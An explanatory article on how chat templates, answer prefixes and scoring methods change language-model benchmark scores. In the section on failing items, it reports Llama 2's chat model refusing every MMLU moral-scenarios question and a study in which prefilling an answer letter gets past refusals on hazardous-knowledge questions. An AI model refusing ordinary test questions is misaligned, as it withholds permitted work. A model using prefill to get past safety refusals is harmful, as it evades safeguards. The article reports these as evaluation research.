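# Answer prefixes and chat templates in language-model evaluation

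## How a chat model is asked a question and how its answer is scored

An evaluation gives a language model a set of test questions and turns its replies into a score. Software first wraps each question in a chat template, a layout that ships with the model and uses special marks to show who is speaking. The evaluator can also write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "The correct option is:", for the model to continue. These words are called an answer prefix, or prefill. Both the template and the prefix can change the score without changing the model or the question, because they can affect whether the model answers and whether software can read the answer.

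### Tokens and conversations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of " tokenization", which splits into " token" and "ization". The first token includes the space. An "A" that follows a space and an "A" at the start of a line are therefore usually different tokens, which matters when software looks for a letter. As a rule of thumb, an English token covers three or four characters. The Qwen vocabulary holds about 151,000 tokens.

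Given some text, a chat model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software builds the whole reply by repeatedly picking one token (often the most probable), adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text.

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. The first is pre-training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company converted a large multilingual collection of text into tokens and trained the model to predict the next token. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. If a base model is given a quiz question, it may answer it, or it may write another question, because quiz sheets contain both.

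The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the base model further on examples of instructions and good replies, often over several turns. The result is called an instruction-tuned or chat model. It still only continues a sequence of tokens, as stressed in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company whose software library runs many openly available models. But the training examples in this stage have special tokens at the start and end of each turn, so the model learns to write a reply where one belongs. The layout of these examples is the model's native format. Native formats differ even between closely related models. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different tokens to mark the user's turn.

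### One question in four forms

Many of the evaluations in this field use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Here is one of its items, slightly reworded from the version in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, as plain text:

```
Question: How does glucose get into a muscle cell?
A. Through GLUT4 transporter proteins
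B. Only when insulin is present
C. Through the enzyme hexokinase
D. Through monocarboxylic acid transporters
Answer:
```

The correct answer is A. A plain-text prompt suits a base model because it ends with "Answer:", and a letter is likely to come next. Evaluators commonly put five solved questions before the prompt to make a letter even more likely.

For a chat model, the evaluator starts instead from a list of messages, each with a role and content. The role "system" is for standing directions on how to behave, "user" is for the person asking, and "assistant" is for the model's own replies. The glucose question needs only one message, with the role "user" and the question and its options as content. The evaluator might add a format instruction, such as a request to reply with a single letter, but the model might not follow it.

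The chat template, a small program that Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) calls a programmed recipe, then turns the list into one string. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are convenient to compare because their templates are public, though both models date from 2024 and have newer successors. Qwen's documentation sets out one format, Meta's *Llama 3.1* sets out the other, and *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) prints the two together with their default text. The table shows how each template formats the glucose question, piece by piece, with the special tokens described in words.

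| Piece of the string, in order | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very beginning | Nothing | A start-of-text marker |
| Opening of the system turn | A turn-opening marker, the word "system", one line break | The word "system" between two header markers, then two line breaks |
| Default system text | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and, on a new line, "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024", then a blank line |
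| Close of the system turn | A turn-closing marker and a line break | An end-of-turn marker with no line break |
| User turn | The question and options, with the same markers and the word "user" | The question and options, with the same markers and the word "user" |
| Generation prompt | A turn-opening marker, the word "assistant", one line break | The word "assistant" between two header markers, then two line breaks |
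| Answer prefix, if the evaluator adds one | "The correct option is:" | "The correct option is:" |

The generation prompt opens the assistant's turn without closing it. If the prompt is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's guide.

The evaluator in this example wrote no system message, but both strings contain one because the templates add it. Qwen2.5's template adds a line about being a helpful assistant, and Llama 3.1's adds two dates. If the evaluator does supply a system message, it replaces the default text in Qwen2.5 but is placed after the dates in Llama 3.1.

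These insertions are easy to miss. The forum user yuchenlin, in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, noticed the Llama 3.1 dates only when comparing the template with the version from before an update, and another user complained that the hidden text was causing "massive headaches". Anyone who repeated a test after the update would have sent the model a different string. A Meta representative confirmed that the dates were intentional in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a thread about another Llama model, and added that that model's template fills in the current date automatically. The same question therefore produces a new string every day unless the evaluator fixes the date. However, Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, has no default text, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*.

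The last row of the table shows the fourth form of the question. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) places the prefix directly after the marker that starts the assistant's turn, so the model processes those words just as it would process words it had generated itself. After "The correct option is:" the natural next token is a letter, because a letter completes the sentence that the model appears to have begun. A format instruction, by contrast, is a request for a letter placed outside the assistant's turn.

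A template normally ends every message with an end-of-turn marker, so a prefix that an evaluator passes in as an assistant message looks like a finished reply, with nothing left to continue. *Fix Llama 3.1 Chat Template to Properly Handle add_generation_prompt*, a user's proposed change to that template, was an attempt to leave the marker out. The user withdrew it when a solution appeared that didn't require changing the template, and Hugging Face's library now has a setting that strips the marker. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer complicate this further, because a prefix can land either inside the reasoning or after it.

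### Two ways to score the reply

First-token scoring does not wait for the model to write anything. The software reads the probabilities for the next token, looks only at the four option letters, and takes the highest. If x is the whole string that the model received, then

answer = the letter *a* in {A, B, C, D} with the largest P(*a* | x).

Suppose that, after the generation prompt, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.25, "A" 0.06, "B" 0.03, and "C" and "D" 0.01 each. The software compares only the four letters, picks A and marks the glucose question correct, although the model would almost certainly have started its reply with some other word. The four letters together have only 11% of the probability. With an answer prefix they might have 95%, and the software would be comparing tokens the model was likely to write.

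The method takes little compute because the model runs only once per question. A variant compares the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together, and the choice between the two can change the score substantially. In 2023 Hugging Face ran both on MMLU with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.6% when comparing letters and 48.8% when comparing full answers.

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and software then finds the answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. Evaluators sometimes have to use this method. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that the HELM evaluation project switched to generated answers because many companies' interfaces, including Claude 3's, did not provide token probabilities.

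Extracting answers accurately is difficult. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,070 replies to opinion-survey questions by hand and checked several extraction methods against the labels. Simple string matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small language model, was right 35% of the time with no examples and 72% with four. After fine-tuning on labelled replies, it was right 99% of the time.

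The two scoring methods can give quite different scores for the same model. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports MMLU results for Google's Gemma 7B of 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. For a Mistral model of similar size, the figures were 53.2% and 53.6%, so the gap between the two models is 23 points by first token but only 3 by written answer. The methods can also disagree on individual questions when their totals are close. Wang and colleagues found that they picked different answers on 15% of MMLU questions for an early Mistral 7B whose totals were less than a point apart, and on 51% for the 7B chat version of Llama 2. These are all small models by current standards, and the disagreement shrank with size, to 13% for the 70B Llama 2.

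### Failing an item without lacking the knowledge

A model that has learned how glucose gets into muscle can still lose the mark on the glucose question because it declines to answer, opens with a preamble, or gives an answer that the software cannot read. The two scoring methods treat these cases differently.

Chat models sometimes refuse to answer questions in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues found that the 7B Llama 2 chat model refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", so it failed the subject completely when scored on its written replies. First-token scoring hid the refusals because it picks the answer letter with the highest probability, even when the model would refuse in its written reply.

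There is also fairly direct evidence that a refusal need not mean ignorance. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each question ten times without the answer options and counted the refusals, then asked the questions with the options included. The model chose the correct letter about as often on questions it had mostly refused as on questions it had never refused. Qwen3-8B, another small model, showed the same pattern, though it refused much less to begin with.

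A preamble is an opening such as "Sure" or "I believe the answer is A". It causes errors in first-token scoring because the answer comes several words too late, but it does no harm when software reads the whole reply. Cappelletti and colleagues call this problem first-token misalignment. They distinguish it from first-token misinterpretation, in which the reply begins with a valid letter but the letter means something else. Their example is a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C". This second error could favour the model on the glucose question, where the correct option is A. A model that tends to begin with "A muscle cell" could be scored as correct whatever it went on to say.

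A scoring rule can't always extract a choice from a generated answer. The reply might name the GLUT4 protein without giving a letter, or compare A and B at such length that it reaches the length limit before choosing. A person would often understand the first reply at once, but a rule that searches for "Answer: A" would miss it, and the item would be marked wrong unless the evaluator looked at the replies.

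Evaluators call the choices that prevent such losses elicitation, because they are meant to draw out an ability the model already has. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also uses the word for methods beyond templates and prefixes, from careful prompt wording to giving a model external tools. This matters to the institute because weak elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A low score is therefore ambiguous until the evaluator has ruled out the format as its cause. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for automated evaluations, accordingly places elicitation experiments in the protocol design stage, before anyone writes the evaluation code.

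## How evaluation software assembles the prompt

Evaluators rarely write each prompt by hand. Many use the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI. It builds each prompt from a dataset row, a settings file for the test and a few options the evaluator chooses when starting the run. A small change in any of these can change the tokens the model receives, often without an error message.

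### From dataset row to model input

The harness calls each test a task. According to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, a task's settings file has one rule for writing the question, another for the correct answer and, in multiple-choice tests, a third for the options. For the glucose question, the first rule would produce the text from "Question:" to "Answer:", and the third the letters A to D.

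The source code in EleutherAI's *Task Class* shows the order in which the harness then builds the prompt:

1. It joins the evaluator's system instruction to the task's own description, if either exists, and makes them a system message.
2. It adds worked examples, each a question with its answer, if the evaluator asked for any.
3. It adds the test question without its answer.
4. It adds the answer prefix, if there is one, as the beginning of the answer.
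5. It passes the messages through the chat template or, if the template is off, joins them as plain text.

Tokenization is the last step. In the first step, a task description counts as a system message, so adding one also replaces Qwen2.5's default system message.

What happens next depends on the task's output type. For a generated answer, the model writes until it reaches a stop sequence. For multiple choice, the harness makes one request per option. As EleutherAI's *LM Base Class* explains, each request is a pair made up of a context (the prompt) and a continuation (the option), and the model returns the log-probability of the continuation. If x is the context and the option consists of the tokens c₁ to cₙ, then

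score = log P(c₁ | x) + log P(c₂ | x, c₁) + … + log P(cₙ | x, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

The option with the highest score is the model's answer. When every option is a single letter, the sum usually has one term, so the method is first-token scoring.

### Three settings and the strings they produce

`apply_chat_template` turns on the chat template. With `fewshot_as_multiturn`, the worked examples become alternating user and assistant turns instead of sharing one user message. The answer prefix goes in `gen_prefix`. The table shows the prompt string for the glucose question with one worked example, whose answer is B.

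| Settings | The string, in order |
|---|---|
| All three off | Example question, "Answer: B", a blank line, glucose question, "Answer:" |
| `apply_chat_template` on, `fewshot_as_multiturn` off | One user turn containing the example, its answer and the glucose question; then the generation prompt |
| Both on | A user turn with the example question; an assistant turn with "B"; a user turn with the glucose question; then the generation prompt |
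| Both on, `gen_prefix` set to "The correct option is:" | The same turns, but the string ends inside an open assistant turn, after "The correct option is:" |

With alternating turns, the model sees a conversation in which the assistant has already replied with a bare letter, whereas in a single user message the same letters are part of the user's text. The prefix also appears in the worked examples unless the task overrides it, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*. The example's answer would then become "The correct option is: B". If the chat template is off, the harness puts the prefix at the end of the plain text.

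Evaluators can change the layout without meaning to. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of models shrunk to run on less hardware, found that version 0.4.12 of the harness turns on `fewshot_as_multiturn` whenever the template is on, even if the evaluator never set it. The harness's own guide, EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, documents this behaviour and the option that disables it. Two teams could therefore both report "five examples, chat template on" after sending different strings.

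### Why the separating space disappears

In plain text, a space separates "Answer:" from the letter. The harness attaches that space to the continuation, so it scores " A", the token found in ordinary text, rather than "A".

When a chat template is applied, the answer letter comes directly after the generation prompt instead of "Answer:". A chat model's reply normally starts there without a space, so the harness sets the separator to an empty string and scores "A" instead of " A". If it kept the space, it would compare four tokens that the model hardly ever produces at that point.

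This behaviour dates from version 0.4.6. The version 0.4.7 release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues) list it as a backwards-incompatible change that particularly affects multiple-choice tasks. Scores from older and newer versions may not be comparable, even if every setting has the same name.

### Three small errors, seen as tokens

The next table shows how three common mistakes affect a prompt that should end with "The correct option is:".

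| Prompt | Tokens the model receives | What the model has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | …, " correct", " option", " is", ":" | An unfinished sentence, for which " A" is a natural next token |
| Stray space at the end | …, " option", " is", ":", " " | A sentence with a loose space after it, where " A" would make a double space |
| Duplicated start token | Start-of-text marker, start-of-text marker, …, " is", ":" | The right sentence, but in a string with an opening the model did not see in training |
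| Closed assistant turn | …, " option", " is", ":", end-of-turn marker | A conversation in which the assistant has finished speaking |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, cited in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that whitespace could change accuracy by up to 11% and alter the ranking of models. They recommended tokenizing the space together with the answer letter.

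A missing space can also distort results. Guo and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question inside a longer prompt and asked them to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly. One Mistral model's template left no separator before the reply. On 30 of 64 items, that model's most probable next token was a letter answering the quoted question, not a forecast. After the researchers appended one space, this happened on 1 item. They also found that all five permitted forecasts began with the same token for Phi-3, a small model, so they could not be distinguished by scoring the first token alone.

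Some software repairs the boundary automatically. The generation code in *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, removes a badly split token from the end of the prompt, then forces the model to reproduce the missing characters before it continues freely. The chat template can also alter an answer prefix. The Llama 3.1 template in the forum thread *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?* trims whitespace from both ends of every message. The prefix "The answer is: " therefore loses its final space, and software that then scores a bare "A" measures how likely the model is to write "is:A".

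**Start tokens.** Llama 3.1's template writes a start-of-text marker, and the tokenizer can add another. This happens in the code irvingjr posted in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, which applies the template first and then tokenizes the text with the option to add special tokens switched on. The second marker shifts every later token by one position, which can change the reply. Hugging Face recommends templating and tokenizing in a single step, or switching the option off.

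Leaving out the start token can badly lower a model's scores. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, the user smart-liu reported "terrible results" for Google's Gemma-7B from an old version of the harness that omitted the token. The other models smart-liu tried ran normally. Updating the harness brought Gemma's results into line with the published ones.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `continue_final_message` setting strips the end-of-turn marker after a prefix. It conflicts with `add_generation_prompt`, which opens a new assistant turn, and Transformers returns an error if a user enables both. The harness avoids the conflict by turning off the generation prompt whenever `gen_prefix` has a value.

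This works only if the template follows the setting. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found that the original template for Microsoft's Phi-4 added an assistant opening regardless of the setting.

### Why probability scoring needs a raw-text endpoint

So far the evaluator has controlled the whole string, but that isn't always possible when the model runs on someone else's computers and the evaluator reaches it through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests. A completion endpoint takes a string and continues it, but a chat endpoint takes a list of messages, applies the template itself and returns a reply.

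The harness supports MMLU and other probability-based tasks only through completion endpoints. These tasks require the probability of a particular letter at a particular position. A suitable completion endpoint can take the prompt and the letter as one string and return a probability for each token in it. A chat endpoint cannot do this, because the template wraps a letter sent as a message in its own turn, and the endpoint writes a new reply instead of scoring the text it received. Some chat endpoints report probabilities for the most likely tokens in a reply, but an option letter may not be among them.

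An evaluator with a completion endpoint can still use a chat template by having the harness apply it locally and send the finished string. Without such an endpoint, evaluators usually switch to generated answers, as HELM did.

EvalScope, another open evaluation framework, takes this approach for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its *mmlu pro* prompt includes instructions to think step by step and finish with a line of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]", so software can search for a fixed pattern. This works through a chat endpoint and lets the model reason before answering, but the model has to follow the instructions and the extraction rule has to match its output.

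The harness has the same weakness when it reads generated answers. It has a strict and a flexible extraction rule for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports that the strict rule rejected 617 of 1,000 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The audit's own extractor marked 336 of those replies correct. The model had written a dollar sign before the number, as in "$18", which the strict rule didn't allow. Accuracy on the same replies was 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the looser reading.

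### Template bugs that changed results

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides a clear example of a template bug. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run the model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The test sent 4,000 requests and counted valid tool calls, which are the model's structured requests to run an outside function such as a search. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid calls, while the first run on vLLM produced 218.

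Most of the failures came from a missing generation prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passed a model's template function only the settings it explicitly declared. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped the setting, and the prompt ended after the user's message. The model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a structured reply. The author located the fault by building the prompt string separately and sending it to the completion endpoint, where most of the failures disappeared.

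In a second template bug, vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. After Moonshot fixed both bugs, the count rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The post doesn't measure each fix separately, so the gain from the generation prompt alone is unknown.

Bugs also occur in the code that prepares messages for the template. The harness's MMLU-Pro task used to put the answers to its worked examples in the user's turns when a template was on. Sutawika and colleagues (2026) list the correction in the notes for version 0.4.12, released in May 2026, but don't say how much it changed scores. Sometimes the developer finds an error after others have tested the model. In *EuroLLM eval*, phmartins reported a corrected template for EuroLLM-1.7B and asked evaluators who had used the old one to rerun their tests.

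### Checking the prompt before trusting the score

The easiest check is to read a few finished prompts. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* recommends `--write_out`, which prints the prompts for the first few questions. It also warns about a mistake that is hard to see in a settings file, where a line break written as `\n` inside single quotes becomes a backslash and the letter n. If the stop sequence is written this way, the model will write past the point where it should have stopped.

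Logged prompts are better evidence of whether a chat template was applied than recorded settings are. In *Chat template not being used despite passing --apply_chat_template option* (juliafalcao, 2024), a user had turned the template on, but the results file listed the template as "null". A maintainer suggested checking the logged samples, where any chat formatting would be visible.

Errors can still go unnoticed in printed text because it does not show where one token ends and the next begins. vLLM's post therefore calls the final sequence of token IDs, the numbers that represent tokens, the "ultimate ground truth". Some newer models may have no templated text to print. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that Kimi K3 uses a Python program to build the token sequence directly.

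Along with each log-probability, the harness also records whether the model would have produced that option by always choosing the most probable token. If this is false for all four letters on many questions, the model would have written something else, and the prompt is worth checking.

Developers can help by publishing reference results. Moonshot released a set of tests with Kimi K2.6 that lets users compare their own installation with the company's service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes these tests.

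Evaluators need to check the assembled prompt for every model, even within one family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four sizes of the same model and checked every prompt by converting it to tokens and back. With reasoning switched off, the generation prompt had 10 tokens for the two smaller sizes and 14 for the two larger ones, because the larger models' template added an empty reasoning block.

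## What the chat template does to scores

A chat template can raise a model's score, leave it unchanged, or lower it by tens of points. One would expect an increase because the template matches the layout that the model saw in training, and an early test showed one. The unchanged and lower scores came from later experiments, mostly on tasks with short answers.

All of these experiments use open models, because an evaluator can't switch off the template behind a commercial chat endpoint. Most of the models are small by current standards.

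### An early test in which every model gained

IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or replying only in JSON, a structured data format. In a 2024 Hugging Face article on chat formats, Furman ran seven open chat models on IFEval with and without their templates. All seven scored higher with the template. Zephyr-7B gained the most, 39 points, but still had the lowest score of the seven. The margin of error was about 3 to 4 points either way, so chance can't explain a gain that large.

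This is probably because, without the template's turn markers, a model may add to the request instead of carrying it out, or keep writing after it has finished. Either would break a word limit or make the JSON invalid.

The templated runs also included the system message "You are a helpful assistant." for models that accept one, so part of the gain could come from that message. Furman did not expect the result to hold for every kind of test.

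Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, adopted chat templates later that year, and not every score went up. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, the user Etherll complained that a variant of Qwen2.5-7B did much worse when the leaderboard retested it with its template, but gave no figures. A maintainer replied that a model with a template should normally be tested with it, and acknowledged that the leaderboard used only the latest run, whatever its format.

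### Tests in which the template lowered scores

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, gave six chat models the same 200 mathematics questions both in plain text and inside a chat template. The prompt asked for only the final answer, inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, and included one worked example ("What is 1+1?"). Replies were limited to 50 tokens, and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off.

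| Model, largest loss first | Change in points | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −39.0 | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.0 | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | −15.5 | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.5 | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.0 | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | 34.0% | 33.5% |

The difference is one question for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen2.5-3B, which is weak evidence of any effect. The three largest losses are far too big to be noise, and one of them moves Qwen3-32B from second place to last.

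The template also made two other changes. Three of the models received a system message that the plain-text version lacked. The plain-text prompt ended with "Answer:", so the reply came directly after that word, but the template put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, with the generation prompt after it. In plain text, "Answer:" therefore worked a little like an answer prefix, and the templated version lost that help.

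Results for Google's Gemma 3 were more mixed. *CALLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) tested the 12-billion-parameter chat version in its native format and in the Alpaca format, a simple layout with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". On eight varied tasks, from code completion to summarizing meetings, the average score was 0.31 in the Alpaca format and 0.21 in the native format, which did not score higher on any task. On 19 dialogue tasks, the average was 0.34 in the Alpaca format and 0.35 in the native format.

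The averages are nearly tied because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. In the native format, scores fell by 0.4 to 0.8 on tasks that call for written text and rose by about as much on tasks that call for a choice. The Alpaca format is also a fixed layout, so the experiment does not show how Gemma performs on bare text.

### How a limit on reply length can reverse the result

The clearest explanation for some of these losses and gains is that the reply was cut off. Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B without a worked example on two sets of arithmetic word problems, ASDiv (2,305 questions) and MAWPS (520), varying both the template and the maximum reply length.

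| Maximum reply | ASDiv, plain text | ASDiv, template | MAWPS, plain text | MAWPS, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.4% | 40.1% | 0.6% | 36.3% |
| 512 tokens | 89.8% | 83.3% | 69.6% | 63.3% |

With a 50-token limit, the chat template seems to help the model, but with 512 tokens it lowers the score by about 6 points. The plain-text scores were near zero at 50 tokens mainly because of the limit, not poor arithmetic. The model ignored the instruction to give only the answer, started to reason and ran out of tokens before writing the boxed answer. With the template, it more often answered in time. The 512-token limit let it reason first and still box its answer, so the template no longer had that advantage.

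The template has the opposite effect on other models. On the same ASDiv questions, with the same 50-token limit, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 70.6% to 47.9%. An evaluator therefore can't predict from one model's results whether a template will help another under a tight limit.

Qwen3-32B's score most likely also fell from 40% to 1% because its replies were cut off. This model tends to reason even when told not to. In plain text, on the hardest of five levels of mathematics questions, it scored 5.6% with a limit of 50 tokens, 15.4% with 512 and 37.0% with 1,024. Three quarters of its replies had no boxed answer at 50 tokens, and a third still had none at 1,024.

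The effect of a chat template depends on the rest of the prompt. In a larger run on 10,000 questions, 46% of Qwen3-32B's replies lacked a boxed answer when the templated prompt had no worked example. When the researchers added the 1+1 example as an earlier exchange, with the boxed 2 in the assistant's turn, that share fell to 0.2% and accuracy rose from 31.2% to 51.4%. This was the highest accuracy among the six prompts they tried with this model, which had lost the most from a template in a different layout.

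Llama-3.2-3B is a similar case. It lost 18 points when the template wrapped the whole prompt, but with the example in its own turns it scored 18.8%, compared with 19.2% in plain text. The question wording and grading rule also differed between those two runs, so the example's position may not be the only cause.

### Whether a worked example protects the score

A worked example shows the model what a reply should look like, so it might make up for whatever the template disrupts. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this on 1,651 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They ran three models with and without the example, and with and without the template. The table shows accuracy over all five difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions in each.

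| Model | No example, plain text | No example, template | One example, plain text | One example, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 20.9% | 16.4% | 26.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6% | 0.8% | 25.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 1.6% | 35.2% | 34.0% |

The chat template lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 20 points without the example and by about 1 point with it. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the example roughly doubled the drop. Qwen2.5-3B scored close to zero without the example, whether or not the template was used, so only its scores with the example are informative. In that case, the template lowered its score by almost 8 points.

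The example raised accuracy in every pairing, with and without the template, but it protected only one of the three models against the template. All of these replies were limited to 50 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the models had room to finish.

### Training format, task type and scoring method

The idea that a model does best in the format it was trained on fits the IFEval results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the template would then raise chat models' scores on almost every benchmark. The idea might still hold if exam questions look unlike the training data even inside the template, since few people chat in the style of a test paper, but none of these experiments tests that.

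There is also some evidence that the training format itself can be harmful. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, tested whether eight open chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. They tested each model on 400 combinations of text length and sentence position. The score was the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the reply.

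All eight models recalled less with the template than without it. The drop ranged from 0.2 to 14.6 points, with a median of about 3. Without the template, every chat model either beat its base model or came within 3 points of it, so instruction tuning had not destroyed their ability to recall.

Those runs all included an answer prefix. Removing the prefix but keeping the template lowered recall further for six of the models, by almost 13 points in the worst case, and raised it slightly for the other two. The template and the prefix therefore have separate effects. No run omitted both, so the study can't show whether the prefix would matter as much in plain text.

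Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the training conversations are the cause. Many contain questions the model can answer from memory, so it may learn to give less weight to text in the user's turn. To test this, they looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. With the template on, attention shifted from the user's text to the assistant's turn.

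They then artificially increased the model's attention to the user's text. In the 13B chat version of Llama 2, this raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, recovering less than half of the loss from the 95.8% measured without a template. It also slightly lowered the model's score on a reading test that requires arithmetic. The researchers accept that attention may not fully explain the bias.

The effect of **task type** is harder to isolate. The gains on IFEval came from open-ended instructions, and most of the losses came from tasks with short, exact answers, but the studies also used different models, prompts and length limits. The IFEval prompt printed in Furman's article allowed replies of up to 1,280 tokens, about 25 times the limit in most of the mathematics runs.

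Celik and colleagues come closest to a fair test because they tested one model on many kinds of task. Their results don't follow a simple rule. The native format helped with choices in the dialogue tasks but did much worse than the Alpaca format on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

**Scoring method** remains largely untested. The results so far all come from written replies, in which a preamble or a cut-off can lose the model a mark. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) avoided this by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They tested 30 open models on 3,300 quiz questions in six languages and another 5,340 only in French.

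Their main results use plain text because some of the models had no template, and they report templated runs separately. Plain text gives every model the same input, but it is not the chat models' native format. Probability scoring generates no replies, so an evaluator can't detect any effect of this by noticing odd ones. To find out how much the scoring method matters, an evaluator would have to score the same plain and templated prompts both by probability and by generated reply.

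### How a badly formatted baseline inflates a later gain

A poor choice of format is most harmful when someone later claims to have improved on the score. Suppose software can read only half of a model's replies, and 60% of those are correct, so the model scores 30%. A new method that made 90% of the replies readable would raise the score to 54%, even if the model were no better at solving the questions.

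Westerhoff and colleagues found a real case while reproducing a method by Li and colleagues. A model's layers are processing steps that normally run in a fixed order. The method leaves the trained model unchanged but adds a small network, called a router, that selects which layers to skip or run twice for each question. Li and colleagues had reported that this made models more accurate.

The original prompt told the model to format its answer "strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`". Given the prompt as plain text, Qwen3-8B copied that placeholder word for word in 44% of 10,000 replies. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned until it reached the 50-token limit, and 99.5% of its replies had no box.

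With this prompt, the router improved these two models' scores in some runs, but only on questions where the unmodified model's reply had been unusable. It did not help the other two models in the test, whose replies were mostly in the right format.

The researchers then added the 1+1 example to the prompt. On the easiest questions, this alone raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0.9% to 54.2%, whereas the router had added at most about 7 points. With the example in place, the router no longer improved any of the models. They also tried making the same change to the layers for every question. Wherever the router had helped, this fixed change helped more, so the gain didn't depend on choosing a path for each question.

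The reproduction confirmed several of the original findings, including that another path through the layers often leads to a correct answer when the normal one fails. It did not find a router that could pick a better path for each question.

A chat template, like a faulty prompt, can make a method look more effective than it is. With the template on, the router raised Qwen3-8B's score on ASDiv from 47.9% to 66.6%, a gain of almost 19 points. In plain text, the unmodified model already scored 70.6%, and the router added about 1 point. A paper that reported only the templated runs could have claimed a large improvement, even though the router's score with the template was lower than the unmodified model's score in plain text.

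It can also be hard to tell which format produced a published baseline. Li and colleagues' released code applies a template to the Qwen models, but when Westerhoff and colleagues did the same, all three Qwen models scored below the published figures at every difficulty level. On the easiest questions, Qwen3-8B scored 9.9% with the template and 39.7% with plain text, against a published 57.4%.

Further training makes the problem harder to spot because it teaches a model the form of an answer as well as its content. Celik and colleagues report that their training method raised Gemma 3's ScienceQA score from 0.35 to 0.81. They tested the untrained model in both formats and used the higher-scoring one, Alpaca, as the baseline, which was the fairer choice. But the untrained model saw no worked examples in either format, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer.

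The same question arises when researchers train a base model directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH questions using a template made for Qwen's mathematics models. A base model may handle a chat template badly at first and then learn it along with the mathematics. If the score before training is measured with a template the model handles badly, the measured gain includes the improvement from learning the template.

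Testing the baseline in several formats, including plain text, reduces this risk. It also helps to report how many of the baseline's replies were unusable, and the gain on the questions where the baseline gave a usable answer. For the router, that gain was zero or negative.

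## How an answer prefix makes multiple-choice answers readable

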